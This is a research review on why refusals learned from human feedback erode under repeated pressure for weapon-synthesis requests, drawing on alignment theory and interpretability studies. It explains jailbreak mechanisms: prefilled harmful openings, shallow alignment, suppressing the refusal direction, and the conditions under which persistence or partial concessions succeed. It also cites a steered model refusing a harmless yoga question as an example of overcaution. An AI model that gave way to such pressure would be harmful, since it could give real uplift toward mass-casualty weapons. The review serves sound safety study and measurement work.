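# Why refusals learned from human feedback give way under repeated pressure for hazardous synthesis instructions

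## How models are trained to refuse, and how a failure is counted

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one fragment at a time. Companies train these models to help with almost any request and to refuse a few, including requests for instructions to make a chemical or biological weapon. A refusal is any answer that withholds the harmful content, whether it says no outright or politely turns to a safer subject. The training method most closely associated with refusal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a learned measure of human preference.

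Chatbots trained on human feedback usually refuse a direct request for weapon instructions, but some have given detailed answers to users who kept asking. Sustained pressure means repeated attempts, within one conversation, to obtain what the model has refused or would refuse. Explaining its effect requires knowing how models learn to refuse and what researchers count as a failed refusal.

### From predicting text to preferring answers

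A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large base model an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with scraps of legislation and calendar trivia, because web pages often look like that. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this problem an objective mismatch, because training fits the statistics of language while a user wants a particular job done. This stage doesn't teach refusal either. If an answer would normally follow a dangerous question in a document, the model is likely to produce one.

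Instruction training comes next. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model practises predicting those answers, which teaches it the format of question and reply. Later developers followed the pattern set by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage.

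Training by imitation requires someone to write an ideal answer to every prompt, which is harder than comparing two answers. The contractors therefore also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a single number for the answer.

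In one of Lambert's example pairs, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two main points, and then resting. If a contractor prefers the warmer answer, training pushes its score above the blunt one's. Only the gap between the scores matters. In the standard formulation, equal scores predict an even chance that a person would prefer either answer, and a gap of two points predicts about an 88% chance that they would prefer the higher-scoring one.

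Refusal can be trained the same way. Contractors compare an answer that complies with a hazardous request to one that declines. They prefer the one that declines, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The model is learning a noisy pattern in human judgements. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last stage, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score only approximates what people want, so without a constraint this process finds answers that score well but aren't good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the instruction-trained model it started as. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability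 distribution lies from another. The balance between reward and penalty has an exact mathematical solution, and much of the theory of suppressed behaviour starts from it. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. Both this method and RLHF are forms of preference training.

Two features of the original training method are relevant to repeated pressure. First, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training and left training the model to refuse for later work. They reported that in most cases InstructGPT followed a user's instruction even where harm could result. Refusal was therefore added to a system already optimised to comply. Second, the algorithm scored one answer to one prompt and then ended the episode. The prompt could include earlier messages, but the reward applied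 only to that answer, not to the whole conversation. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, argue that most safety training still uses short, isolated examples.

### Why the knowledge stays, and why weapons get special treatment

Developers do not design any of these stages to erase knowledge. Unless they remove the relevant texts beforehand, the base model learns chemistry and biology along with everything else, and preference training then changes how likely the model is to state what it learned. Lambert describes this kind of training as drawing out abilities that the base model already has. He limits the description to lighter forms of training, since the leading laboratories now use so much computation on reinforcement learning that models gain new skills from it. Gaining those skills does not remove the hazardous knowledge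 a model already has.

A model can refuse nearly every question on a subject and still know the subject. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this safely by making models refuse mathematics. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 then refused about 95% of a set of grade-school problems. When the researchers used jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its refusals, the model could still solve the problems, and under the least disruptive jailbreaks it lost little or none of its original accuracy. The refusals came from direct training on examples of refusing, or from a standing instruction, and not from RLHF. Finding out how far the result holds for refusals learned from human preferences would require measurements on models trained that way.

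Companies single out chemical and biological weapons because one success could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets the threshold for that rating if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could, and applied the rating as a precaution. The concern is uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available sources.

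A yes-or-no rule also works badly for synthesis questions, because the same question may come from a student or a poisoner, and a general answer may be harmless where a detailed one is dangerous. OpenAI gives this as its reason for moving away from training models to either comply in full or refuse outright. Its newer method, safe-completions, bases training on the safety of the answer itself, so a model can give a general reply without actionable detail.

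As that change suggests, RLHF is only part of what determines how a current commercial model behaves. Lambert counts it as one of several components, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think before they answer, and says this helps them follow its written policies and resist attempts to get around them. Companies also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones. Whether a commercial chatbot keeps refusing for fifty messages or gives way after five, the result comes from all of these parts together. To attribute it to human feedback, researchers need experiments that change the feedback and keep the rest fixed.

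### What a failure rate is a rate of

A single-turn test consists of one request and one answer. In a multi-turn test, the tester can respond to what the model says and try again after a refusal. Many published tests fall between the two, using dialogues of several turns in which the user's messages are written in advance and don't depend on the model's answers.

Studies mainly report two rates. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having obtained the prohibited content. A safe-response rate is the share of a model's answers at a given point in a conversation that a judge counts as safe. Salmani and Lewis use the safe-response rate and number the messages of both sides, so their "depth 11" is the model's sixth answer and "depth 101" is its fifty-first.

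The two forms can make the same conversations look very different. The table below shows four invented conversations in which a user presses a model for prohibited content and receives five answers.

| Conversation | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Any unsafe answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | no |
| B | safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | yes |
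| C | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | yes |
| D | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | yes |
| Safe-response rate | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% | |

Five of the twenty answers are unsafe, a failure rate of 25%. Three of the four conversations contain an unsafe answer, a failure rate of 75%. Scoring only the last answer would give a rate of 50% and miss conversation C, where the model gave an unsafe answer but ended with a safe one. A single-turn test would cover only the first column and find no failures. All of these figures are correct, but for a hazard where one complete answer may be enough to cause harm, the rate per conversation is closest to what matters, though it doesn't show how long the model refused before giving an unsafe answer.

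Published attack success rates usually resemble the count per conversation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is normally the share of goals an attacker reached by any of the permitted attempts, although the name suggests a share of attacks. More attempts then raise the rate even if the model is no weaker. For example, if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60% (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison had set one technique's best result out of 392 answers against another technique's single answer, so the reported rates of 89% and 31% could not show which technique worked better.

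A user who asks ninety times will see more failures than a user who asks once, and luck alone could explain the difference, because each answer is another chance to fail. The safe-response rate helps to distinguish luck from weakening. With a constant 1% risk per answer, the rate would stay at 99% from the first answer to the ninetieth, while the share of conversations containing at least one failure would climb to 60%. If the safe-response rate falls as the conversation goes on, as it does in the invented table, later answers are more likely to be unsafe than earlier ones, and extra chances cannot fully explain the failures.

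All of these rates depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both fail exactly half the time and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A gap of that size between two commercial models would look like a real difference in how often they fail.

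### Three outcomes that one number can merge

Reports often use the word "success" for any of three outcomes: the model stops refusing, it gives detailed content, or that detailed content is correct. Each is harder to reach than the one before, and only correct detail could help somebody make a weapon.

Some tests check only whether the model has stopped refusing. The crudest search an answer for stock apologies and count the attack as a success if they find none. Nguyen and colleagues got a success rate of 96.0% when they ran such a check on 150 cases. When a judge also assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate for the same cases was 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 had restated the request without answering it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already made the general point that a model must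 be both willing and able to give a useful answer.

Better judges can also fail to separate attempts from usable instructions, sometimes by design. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with openly available weights, sorts each answer into one of four kinds: an attempt at the request, a pivot to other help such as safety resources, a bare refusal, or a clarifying question. On the more harmful grades of request, any attempt counts as a failure, even one that leaves out the harmful details. This rule is sensible for a cautious developer, but the resulting failure rate can include answers with no usable instructions, so a newspaper that reported it as the rate of usable instructions would overstate the danger.

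Correctness is the hardest of the three to establish. Judging a weapon recipe takes specialist knowledge, and laypeople and automated judges can mistake a fluent wrong answer for a correct one. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used questions whose answers they already knew. They found that techniques with similar success at ending refusal reduced accuracy on mathematics by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Newer results weaken the reassurance that the larger losses offered in 2025. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Once its safeguards had failed, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%.

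## What theory predicts about suppressed behaviour

Preference training makes a model less likely to state hazardous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Researchers have used both mathematics and experiments to study the size of this reduction and how a long conversation can reverse it. The mathematical results explain how a refusal could weaken under sustained pressure, but they are much less useful for estimating how often that happens, because each rests on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

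### Reward against the starting model

In RLHF, the reward pulls a model away from its starting point, known as the reference model, and the KL penalty holds it back. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the training goal as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number the developer chooses. A large β keeps the model near the reference, and a small β lets the reward move it further. The model that strikes the best possible balance has a known form:

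π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a possible answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the reference model, and r(x,y) is its reward. Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It is the same for every answer to a given x, so researchers often leave it out and write π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

To prove this, *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) rewrites the training objective as the sum of a term that training cannot affect and −β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the formula above. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the trained model matches the formula exactly.

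This kind of training multiplies the probability the reference model gives each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. The factor can be tiny but is never zero, so any answer the reference model could give remains possible after training. The derivation assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability, which language models do because their final step turns scores into probabilities above zero. This is as true of gibberish as of weapon instructions, so the size of the probability matters more than the fact that it is above zero.

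Suppose a reference model can only comply with a hazardous request or refuse it, and is equally likely to do either. If refusing earns 7β more reward than complying, training multiplies the odds of complying by e⁻⁷, to about 1 to 1,100, or a probability of about 0.09%. If the conversation then changes so that the reference model would be 100 times as likely to comply as to refuse, and the rewards stay the same, the trained model's odds of complying also rise a hundredfold, to about 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

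In this example the reward favours refusal as strongly at the end as at the beginning, so the whole increase comes from the effect of the context on the reference model. Such a shift is plausible because language models continue the text they are given, and earlier messages can make a compliant answer a likely continuation. The formula does not give the size of this shift in real conversations.

Holding the reward fixed is a simplification that could make the predicted probability of compliance too high or too low. Training on long conversations might teach a model that compliance is penalised especially heavily in them, and an advantage of about 11.6β would keep compliance at 0.09% even with reference odds of 100 to 1. The advantage could also shrink, because, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, reward models learn from very little feedback for the range of possible inputs and give inaccurate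 scores to inputs unlike their training data. If the advantage fell from 7β to 5β with reference odds of 100 to 1, the probability of compliance would be about 40%.

A trained network also doesn't match the formula exactly. The formula gives the best answer probabilities for the prompts used in training. The reward model usually isn't used once a user is chatting, so the language model has to generalise from its training to new conversations. The derivation also allows any set of probabilities, whereas a real network has limited capacity and training time.

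Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum but can miss it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that training objectives of this type specify only how much more likely the preferred answer should be than the rejected one, so both can become more or less likely together. If a refusal and a harmful answer each start at 40%, training could make the refusal 100 times as likely as the harmful answer by moving them to 70% and 0.7%, or to 20% and 0.2%. In the second case, almost 80% of the probability would be on other answers, which nobody compared and some of which may be harmful.

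The formula predicts that each answer to a repeated request carries the same small risk of compliance, as long as asking again leaves the reference odds and the reward unchanged. But if the conversation changes what the reference model would output next, the risk per answer can rise by orders of magnitude without any change to the trained model's weights.

### A model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The ill-behaved component starts with a small weight, α. Each sentence of the conversation then shifts the weights, by Bayes' rule, towards the component that was more likely to have produced it.

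The prediction depends mainly on two assumptions. First, each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and the ill-behaved component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. Second, the components stay distinguishable. However much text the ill-behaved component has already produced, its next sentence provides, on average, more than a fixed amount d of evidence about which component wrote it. (Wolf and colleagues call this amount β, but it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) The amount d is measured in nats, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

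If the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 0.001, its odds are 1 to 999. If each sentence adds one nat of evidence for that component, seven sentences multiply the odds by about 1,100 and make the two components roughly equally likely. After ten sentences, the ill-behaved component has about 96% of the weight. Lowering the starting weight to one in a million only doubles the text needed to reach even odds, from seven sentences to fourteen.

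The main theorem turns this into a guarantee. For any small margin ε, there is a prompt after which the model's average behaviour score is below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than:

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

For a weight of 0.001, one nat per sentence and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about eleven sentences. Further theorems show how two common protections change this number. A protective instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/d sentences, which is fewer than five for a hundred answers at one nat per sentence.

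Under a theorem about conversations, persistence in the ordinary sense helps the user less than one might expect. The model's own replies are part of the text, so a refusal counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. The user can still prevail, but needs more text to outweigh the model's replies. Suppose every sentence on either side carries one nat of evidence, and each round consists of two sentences of pressure followed by a three-sentence refusal. The log-odds then move one nat towards good behaviour in each round. After ten rounds, the odds of the ill-behaved component are about 22,000 times lower than at the start.

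By the same reasoning, a reply that partly complies is evidence for the ill-behaved component, so the user needs less further text to succeed. The mixture model thus predicts that a conversation becomes safer after a long run of firm refusals and more dangerous after a partial concession, so the content of the replies matters more than the number of requests.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated the quantities in their theory, using Meta's Llama models and two behaviours from an existing collection of test statements, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They could not extract a true ill-behaved component, so they used a copy of the model trained to show the unwanted behaviour instead. The estimated starting weights ranged from about one in 10 trillion to one in 66 million. Each sentence carried between 5 and 20 nats, however, so even weights this small could grow large within a few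 sentences. For agreeableness in the RLHF-trained Llama 2 13B chat model, the estimates implied a turning point after about three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed at about that length. A standard protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

In the same experiments, the estimate of d was five times smaller for a model without alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. The second effect could outweigh the first. If training cut the weight of bad behaviour from one in a thousand to one in a billion and raised d from one nat to five, the turning point would come after about four sentences instead of seven.

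Real chatbots may not fit the mixture model. Any probability distribution can be split into a better-behaved part and a worse one, so the split itself assumes almost nothing. The strong assumption is that the worse part stays bad and distinct whatever text comes before. This may not hold for a chatbot, because its training format marks which words came from the user, and a model can learn to give hostile user text little weight as evidence about how it should reply. The tested behaviours are also very different from weapon synthesis. A single sentence can be disagreeable, but usable instructions require many correct sentences in a row, and Wolf and colleagues note that their guarantees concern only the model's next sentence.

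### Why training may act mainly on the opening words

The mixture model takes the trained model as given. Other work examines what training changes. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training alters mainly the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern called shallow alignment. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because even the base model can finish a refusal once it has begun, so there is little for training to correct in the later tokens.

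They call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for any small margin ε, each text has a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. The central assumption is that base models have this property on safety training data, for both harmful answers and refusals.

A model learns less from tokens it already predicts with confidence. During training on a text, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so it is 90 times larger for a token at 10% than for one at 99%. The theorem extends this to whole answers. For training by imitation and for direct preference optimisation, the contribution of late tokens shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε and stays small throughout a fixed number of training steps. The trained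 model's predictions late in an answer therefore remain close to those of the base model.

Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave each successive token of these responses. In both models and for both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They regard values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, where many different words could continue the same thought, and describe the result as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

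The difference between 0.5 and nearly 1 matters because at a probability of 0.5 the push on a token is still 0.5, and the theorem's bound is too loose to guarantee any reduction. The theorem also requires training steps to shrink as their number grows. This limits how far the whole model can move, which partly explains the conclusion that late predictions barely change. Later tokens do need less correction than the opening ones, as predicted, but the measurements don't show that training leaves the rest of an answer unchanged.

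The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, but in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the RLHF objective with a different argument. The harm a grader would expect from an answer, given the words so far, changes as the answer unfolds. At some point, which Young calls the harm horizon, the words so far fully determine the harm score. Later words can't change the score, so it provides no basis for training the model to prefer some of them to others. Young proves that the training signal from harm is exactly zero beyond the horizon.

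The formula for the optimum gives the same result. If the opening of an answer fully determines its reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every ending by the same factor, exp(r/β). This factor cancels in the relative probabilities of the endings, so the trained model finishes the answer exactly as the reference model would. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening can also alter later predictions. Young shows that such changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm.

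How shallow the training is then depends on which part of an answer makes it harmful. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the signal distinguishing preferred answers is often concentrated in the early tokens, which is consistent with both theories. Synthesis questions may be different, because a harmless general explanation and a set of usable instructions can open with the same words, and the harm then depends on later details. If the grader scores those details, as OpenAI intends with its safe-completions method, the harm horizon moves further into the answer and training can correct what the model writes there.

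Both theories concern single answers. The model begins a new answer after each user message, so it goes through the well-trained opening again. Shallow alignment alone therefore gives no reason to expect a tenth request to succeed where the first nine failed. It implies that once an answer gets past its opening, training does little to stop the rest, which is why Lyu and colleagues also try training models to return to a refusal partway through. Young notes that a theory of conversations would have to determine how to divide credit and blame among turns, and leaves that problem open.

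### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar inputs

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and when a request brings these aims into conflict, the model puts the others ahead of safety. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered, so it understands the request and answers without its usual caution.

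Both hypotheses fit the formula for the optimum. A single reward covers both helpfulness and safety, so a context that makes complying look more helpful can shrink the reward advantage of refusing. A context in which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation raises the odds of complying under the reference model. The reward advantage may also not carry over to inputs unlike the prompts on which the model learned to refuse.

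Wei and colleagues tested the hypotheses by using them to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. In a control experiment, the researchers reversed the instructions that had created a conflict, and GPT-4 gave no prohibited answers to the same set, which supported the first hypothesis. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy, and the models date from early 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

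The two explanations have stayed in use longer than the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but adds that the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not well enough understood. One difficulty is that both explanations are broad enough to fit almost any failure after it happens, so they are more useful when they are used to make predictions.

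The two explanations predict different effects of persistence. If competing objectives are the main problem, repeating a request should achieve little, because repetition adds no new conflict, but giving the model further reasons to be helpful should achieve more. If mismatched generalisation is the main problem, long conversations should be risky because they are unfamiliar, even when the user offers no new argument. Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses short, isolated examples, which makes the second explanation plausible. That problem would also be easier to fix, since developers could add long conversations to the training data.

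Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem, because the objectives will still conflict and a larger model may gain abilities faster than its safety training expands to cover them. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument is against relying on scale alone, though. A developer can also broaden safety training while enlarging the model, and the theory doesn't determine whether the model's abilities or the coverage of its safety training will grow faster.

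### Redistributed abilities

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that reinforcement learning gives a model no new abilities and only changes how often it uses the ones it has. On this view, safety training makes a model less likely to produce harmful content but leaves it able to do so, and a suitable trigger can bring the behaviour back. They also infer that learned refusals are unlikely to extend to attacks unlike those in training.

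The formula for the optimum supports the first part, since training multiplies probabilities that already exist. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) explains that when a model learns from its own answers, training can reinforce only behaviour the model already produces. In the paper's experiments, two base models of about seven billion parameters learned to exploit users harmfully when a reinforcement learning environment rewarded it. Chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behaviour, because safety training had made harmful answers so rare that there was almost nothing to reinforce.

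That buffer protects a model against bad rewards, but it also limits penalties, because training can't penalise an answer that never comes up. If a model would comply only after forty messages and its training conversations stop at four, the reward can't discourage that compliance.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Shida and colleagues take the redistribution claim from studies of training on reasoning problems, not from studies of refusal. The general claim is also out of date, since Lambert observes that the leading laboratories now use enough reinforcement learning for models to gain new skills. The safety argument depends only on the more modest premise that training leaves hazardous knowledge in place. But that premise doesn't imply that refusals generalise poorly. Training could make harmful answers less likely in a narrow set of contexts or in nearly all of them, and both would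 count as redistribution.

Their experiment can't settle the point. They tested one model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b, on 70 prompts in seven categories of harm. A single technique had a success rate of 14.3%, and a combination of techniques reached 71.4%. Those figures equal one and five categories out of seven, and the paper's breakdown lists them beside exactly those counts, so they may be shares of categories rather than of individual answers. The result suggests that a defence against separate techniques may not hold against several at once. The researchers would have needed a similar model trained another way to attribute this to reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss-20b had also received safety training beyond RLHF.

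### From a possible failure to a failure rate

Wolf and colleagues' main theorem shows only that at least one prompt can elicit the suppressed behaviour. If each sentence of a prompt carries one nat of evidence for the ill-behaved component, a model that gives that component a weight of one in a thousand reaches even odds after about seven sentences, and a model that gives it one in ten trillion does so after about thirty. The theorem applies equally to both, although the first might fail every day in ordinary use and the second might never fail.

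The prompt lengths given by the theorem are also upper bounds, so a user who knew what to write could need less text. Other users might never find a working prompt. Wolf and colleagues partly address how often prompts succeed by proving that most sufficiently long texts produced by the ill-behaved component would work. However, nobody knows how closely the messages real users write resemble those texts.

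The formula for the optimum also leaves open how likely repeated requests are to succeed, because that depends on how far a conversation moves the reference odds and the reward advantage. None of these theories supplies those numbers for synthesis requests. Suppose a user makes fifty requests to the earlier model, which had a 0.09% chance of complying, and each answer is an independent draw. If the conversation leaves that chance unchanged, the user has between a 4% and a 5% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. If the chance of complying is instead 8% throughout, the user's chance is about 99%.

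The theories also represent harmful behaviour as a score or a category, which doesn't distinguish accurate instructions from wrong ones. They leave out the other parts of a commercial system, such as the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which changes the context in which the answer begins.

The accounts can still guide experiments, because they make different predictions about simple cases. In one such case, a user repeats a plain request and receives a full refusal every time. The mixture model predicts that each refusal makes the next answer safer. If the conversation does not affect the odds of a refusal, the rate of safe responses should stay level. Mismatched generalisation predicts that the rate will fall once the conversation grows longer than those in the training data.

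## What measurements inside models show about refusal

When a model's weights are openly available, researchers can read the probability it gives each possible next token and the numbers it computes as it answers. These measurements let them check whether training mainly changes the opening of an answer. They also help researchers work out whether a model that complied with a dangerous request missed the danger or detected it and answered anyway. The results suggest that refusal is a thin addition to a model, partly separate from its ability to detect harm. It is less clear how a long conversation affects either.

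### The opening words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term shallow alignment. They compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with a single refusal phrase 96.7% of the time.

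The researchers then collected a harmful answer to each instruction. At each token, they gave the chat model and its base model the same preceding text and calculated the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Training had made the chat models very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but partway through one, they predicted the rest much as the base models did. When the chat models were given more of a harmful answer to continue, their rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

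Qi and colleagues also measured how much protection the opening of an answer provides by itself. The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. When they started the answers with one of five short refusals, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Without a supplied refusal, the rates for the chat models were 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma. A few words of refusal therefore closed most of the gap between the base and chat models.

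Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to both main stages of training. People who write sample answers don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the training data has no examples of that switch. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that the reward could penalise. The gradient theorem of Lyu and colleagues also implies that the later words of a refusal need little correction.

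The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. It captures all the training between the base model and the chat model, including training in an assistant's general manner, which may also show up mostly in the opening words. Running the same comparison on harmless answers would help separate the two effects.

When alignment is shallow, refusal depends on how the answer opens, and each repeated request is another chance for it to open without a refusal. Qi and colleagues use this to explain why sampling many answers to one harmful request can eventually produce a harmful one.

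### One direction or several

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer updates a list of numbers called activations. The list has 4,096 numbers in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers look for patterns in these lists, called directions, that grow stronger when the text has some property, such as being harmful. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

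*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that each had a single direction in its internal activations that controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models comply with harmful instructions. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. The direction appeared both in the Llama and Gemma models, which had gone through preference training, and in the Qwen and Yi models, which had learned to refuse by fine-tuning on examples, so it isn't specific to preference training.

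A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in three models. These included responses to harmful requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the form of the refusal, such as a statement of policy or a request for more information. The researchers also broke the activations down into finer features and found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, plus specialised features for particular kinds.

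Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare refusals of unsafe questions with refusals of questions the model couldn't answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. Differences between them emerged mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

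These experiments rely partly on interventions, which can create the effects they seem to reveal. A strong intervention may put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. If different interventions then all have the same result, the method may be the reason. Joad and colleagues argue that interventions of this type obscure real differences between kinds of refusal, and they don't present their own as proof of cause. Finding a single direction that controls refusal is therefore better evidence that refusal is easy to control than that its mechanism is simple.

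### Detecting harm without refusing

Early work often treated the refusal direction as a measure of how harmful a request appeared to the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting marks after the instruction. They focused on requests that the model handled wrongly.

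When the model read a harmful request that it would go on to answer, its internal state at the end of the instruction resembled its state for harmful requests that it would refuse. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, its state resembled the one for harmless requests that it would answer. The model had therefore encoded the harm even though it went on to answer. In Llama 2, the similarity between the harm direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

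Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a given request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm direction changed the models' answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This supports the separation between harm and refusal, but "No" is also a word that refusals use. When a reader raised this, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by producing words of refusal.

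The separation matters because a harm signal doesn't by itself make the model refuse. With a similarity of 0.1, moving the activations ten units along the harm direction moves them only one unit along the refusal direction. Later layers have to convert the harm signal into a refusal signal, which they learn to do from the examples in safety training. In a context unlike those examples, the conversion could fail even while the harm signal stays strong, and the model would answer a request that it had internally represented as dangerous. This would be an example of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed.

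However, a low similarity between the harm and refusal directions doesn't show that harm signals trigger refusal unreliably. Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening the harm direction also made models refuse harmless requests, so the two signals normally connect. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) suggests that the connection depends on particular components, reporting that even a very large increase in the harm signal produced no refusal when the components that carry refusal were disabled.

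*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. The direction representing harm in the model's middle layers was much the same across languages, with similarities of about 0.90 to 0.95. The internal change that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers and nearly unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10. A model built this way can detect harm in every language and still refuse more reliably in some than in others. Detection also varied somewhat, with a stronger harm signal in English.

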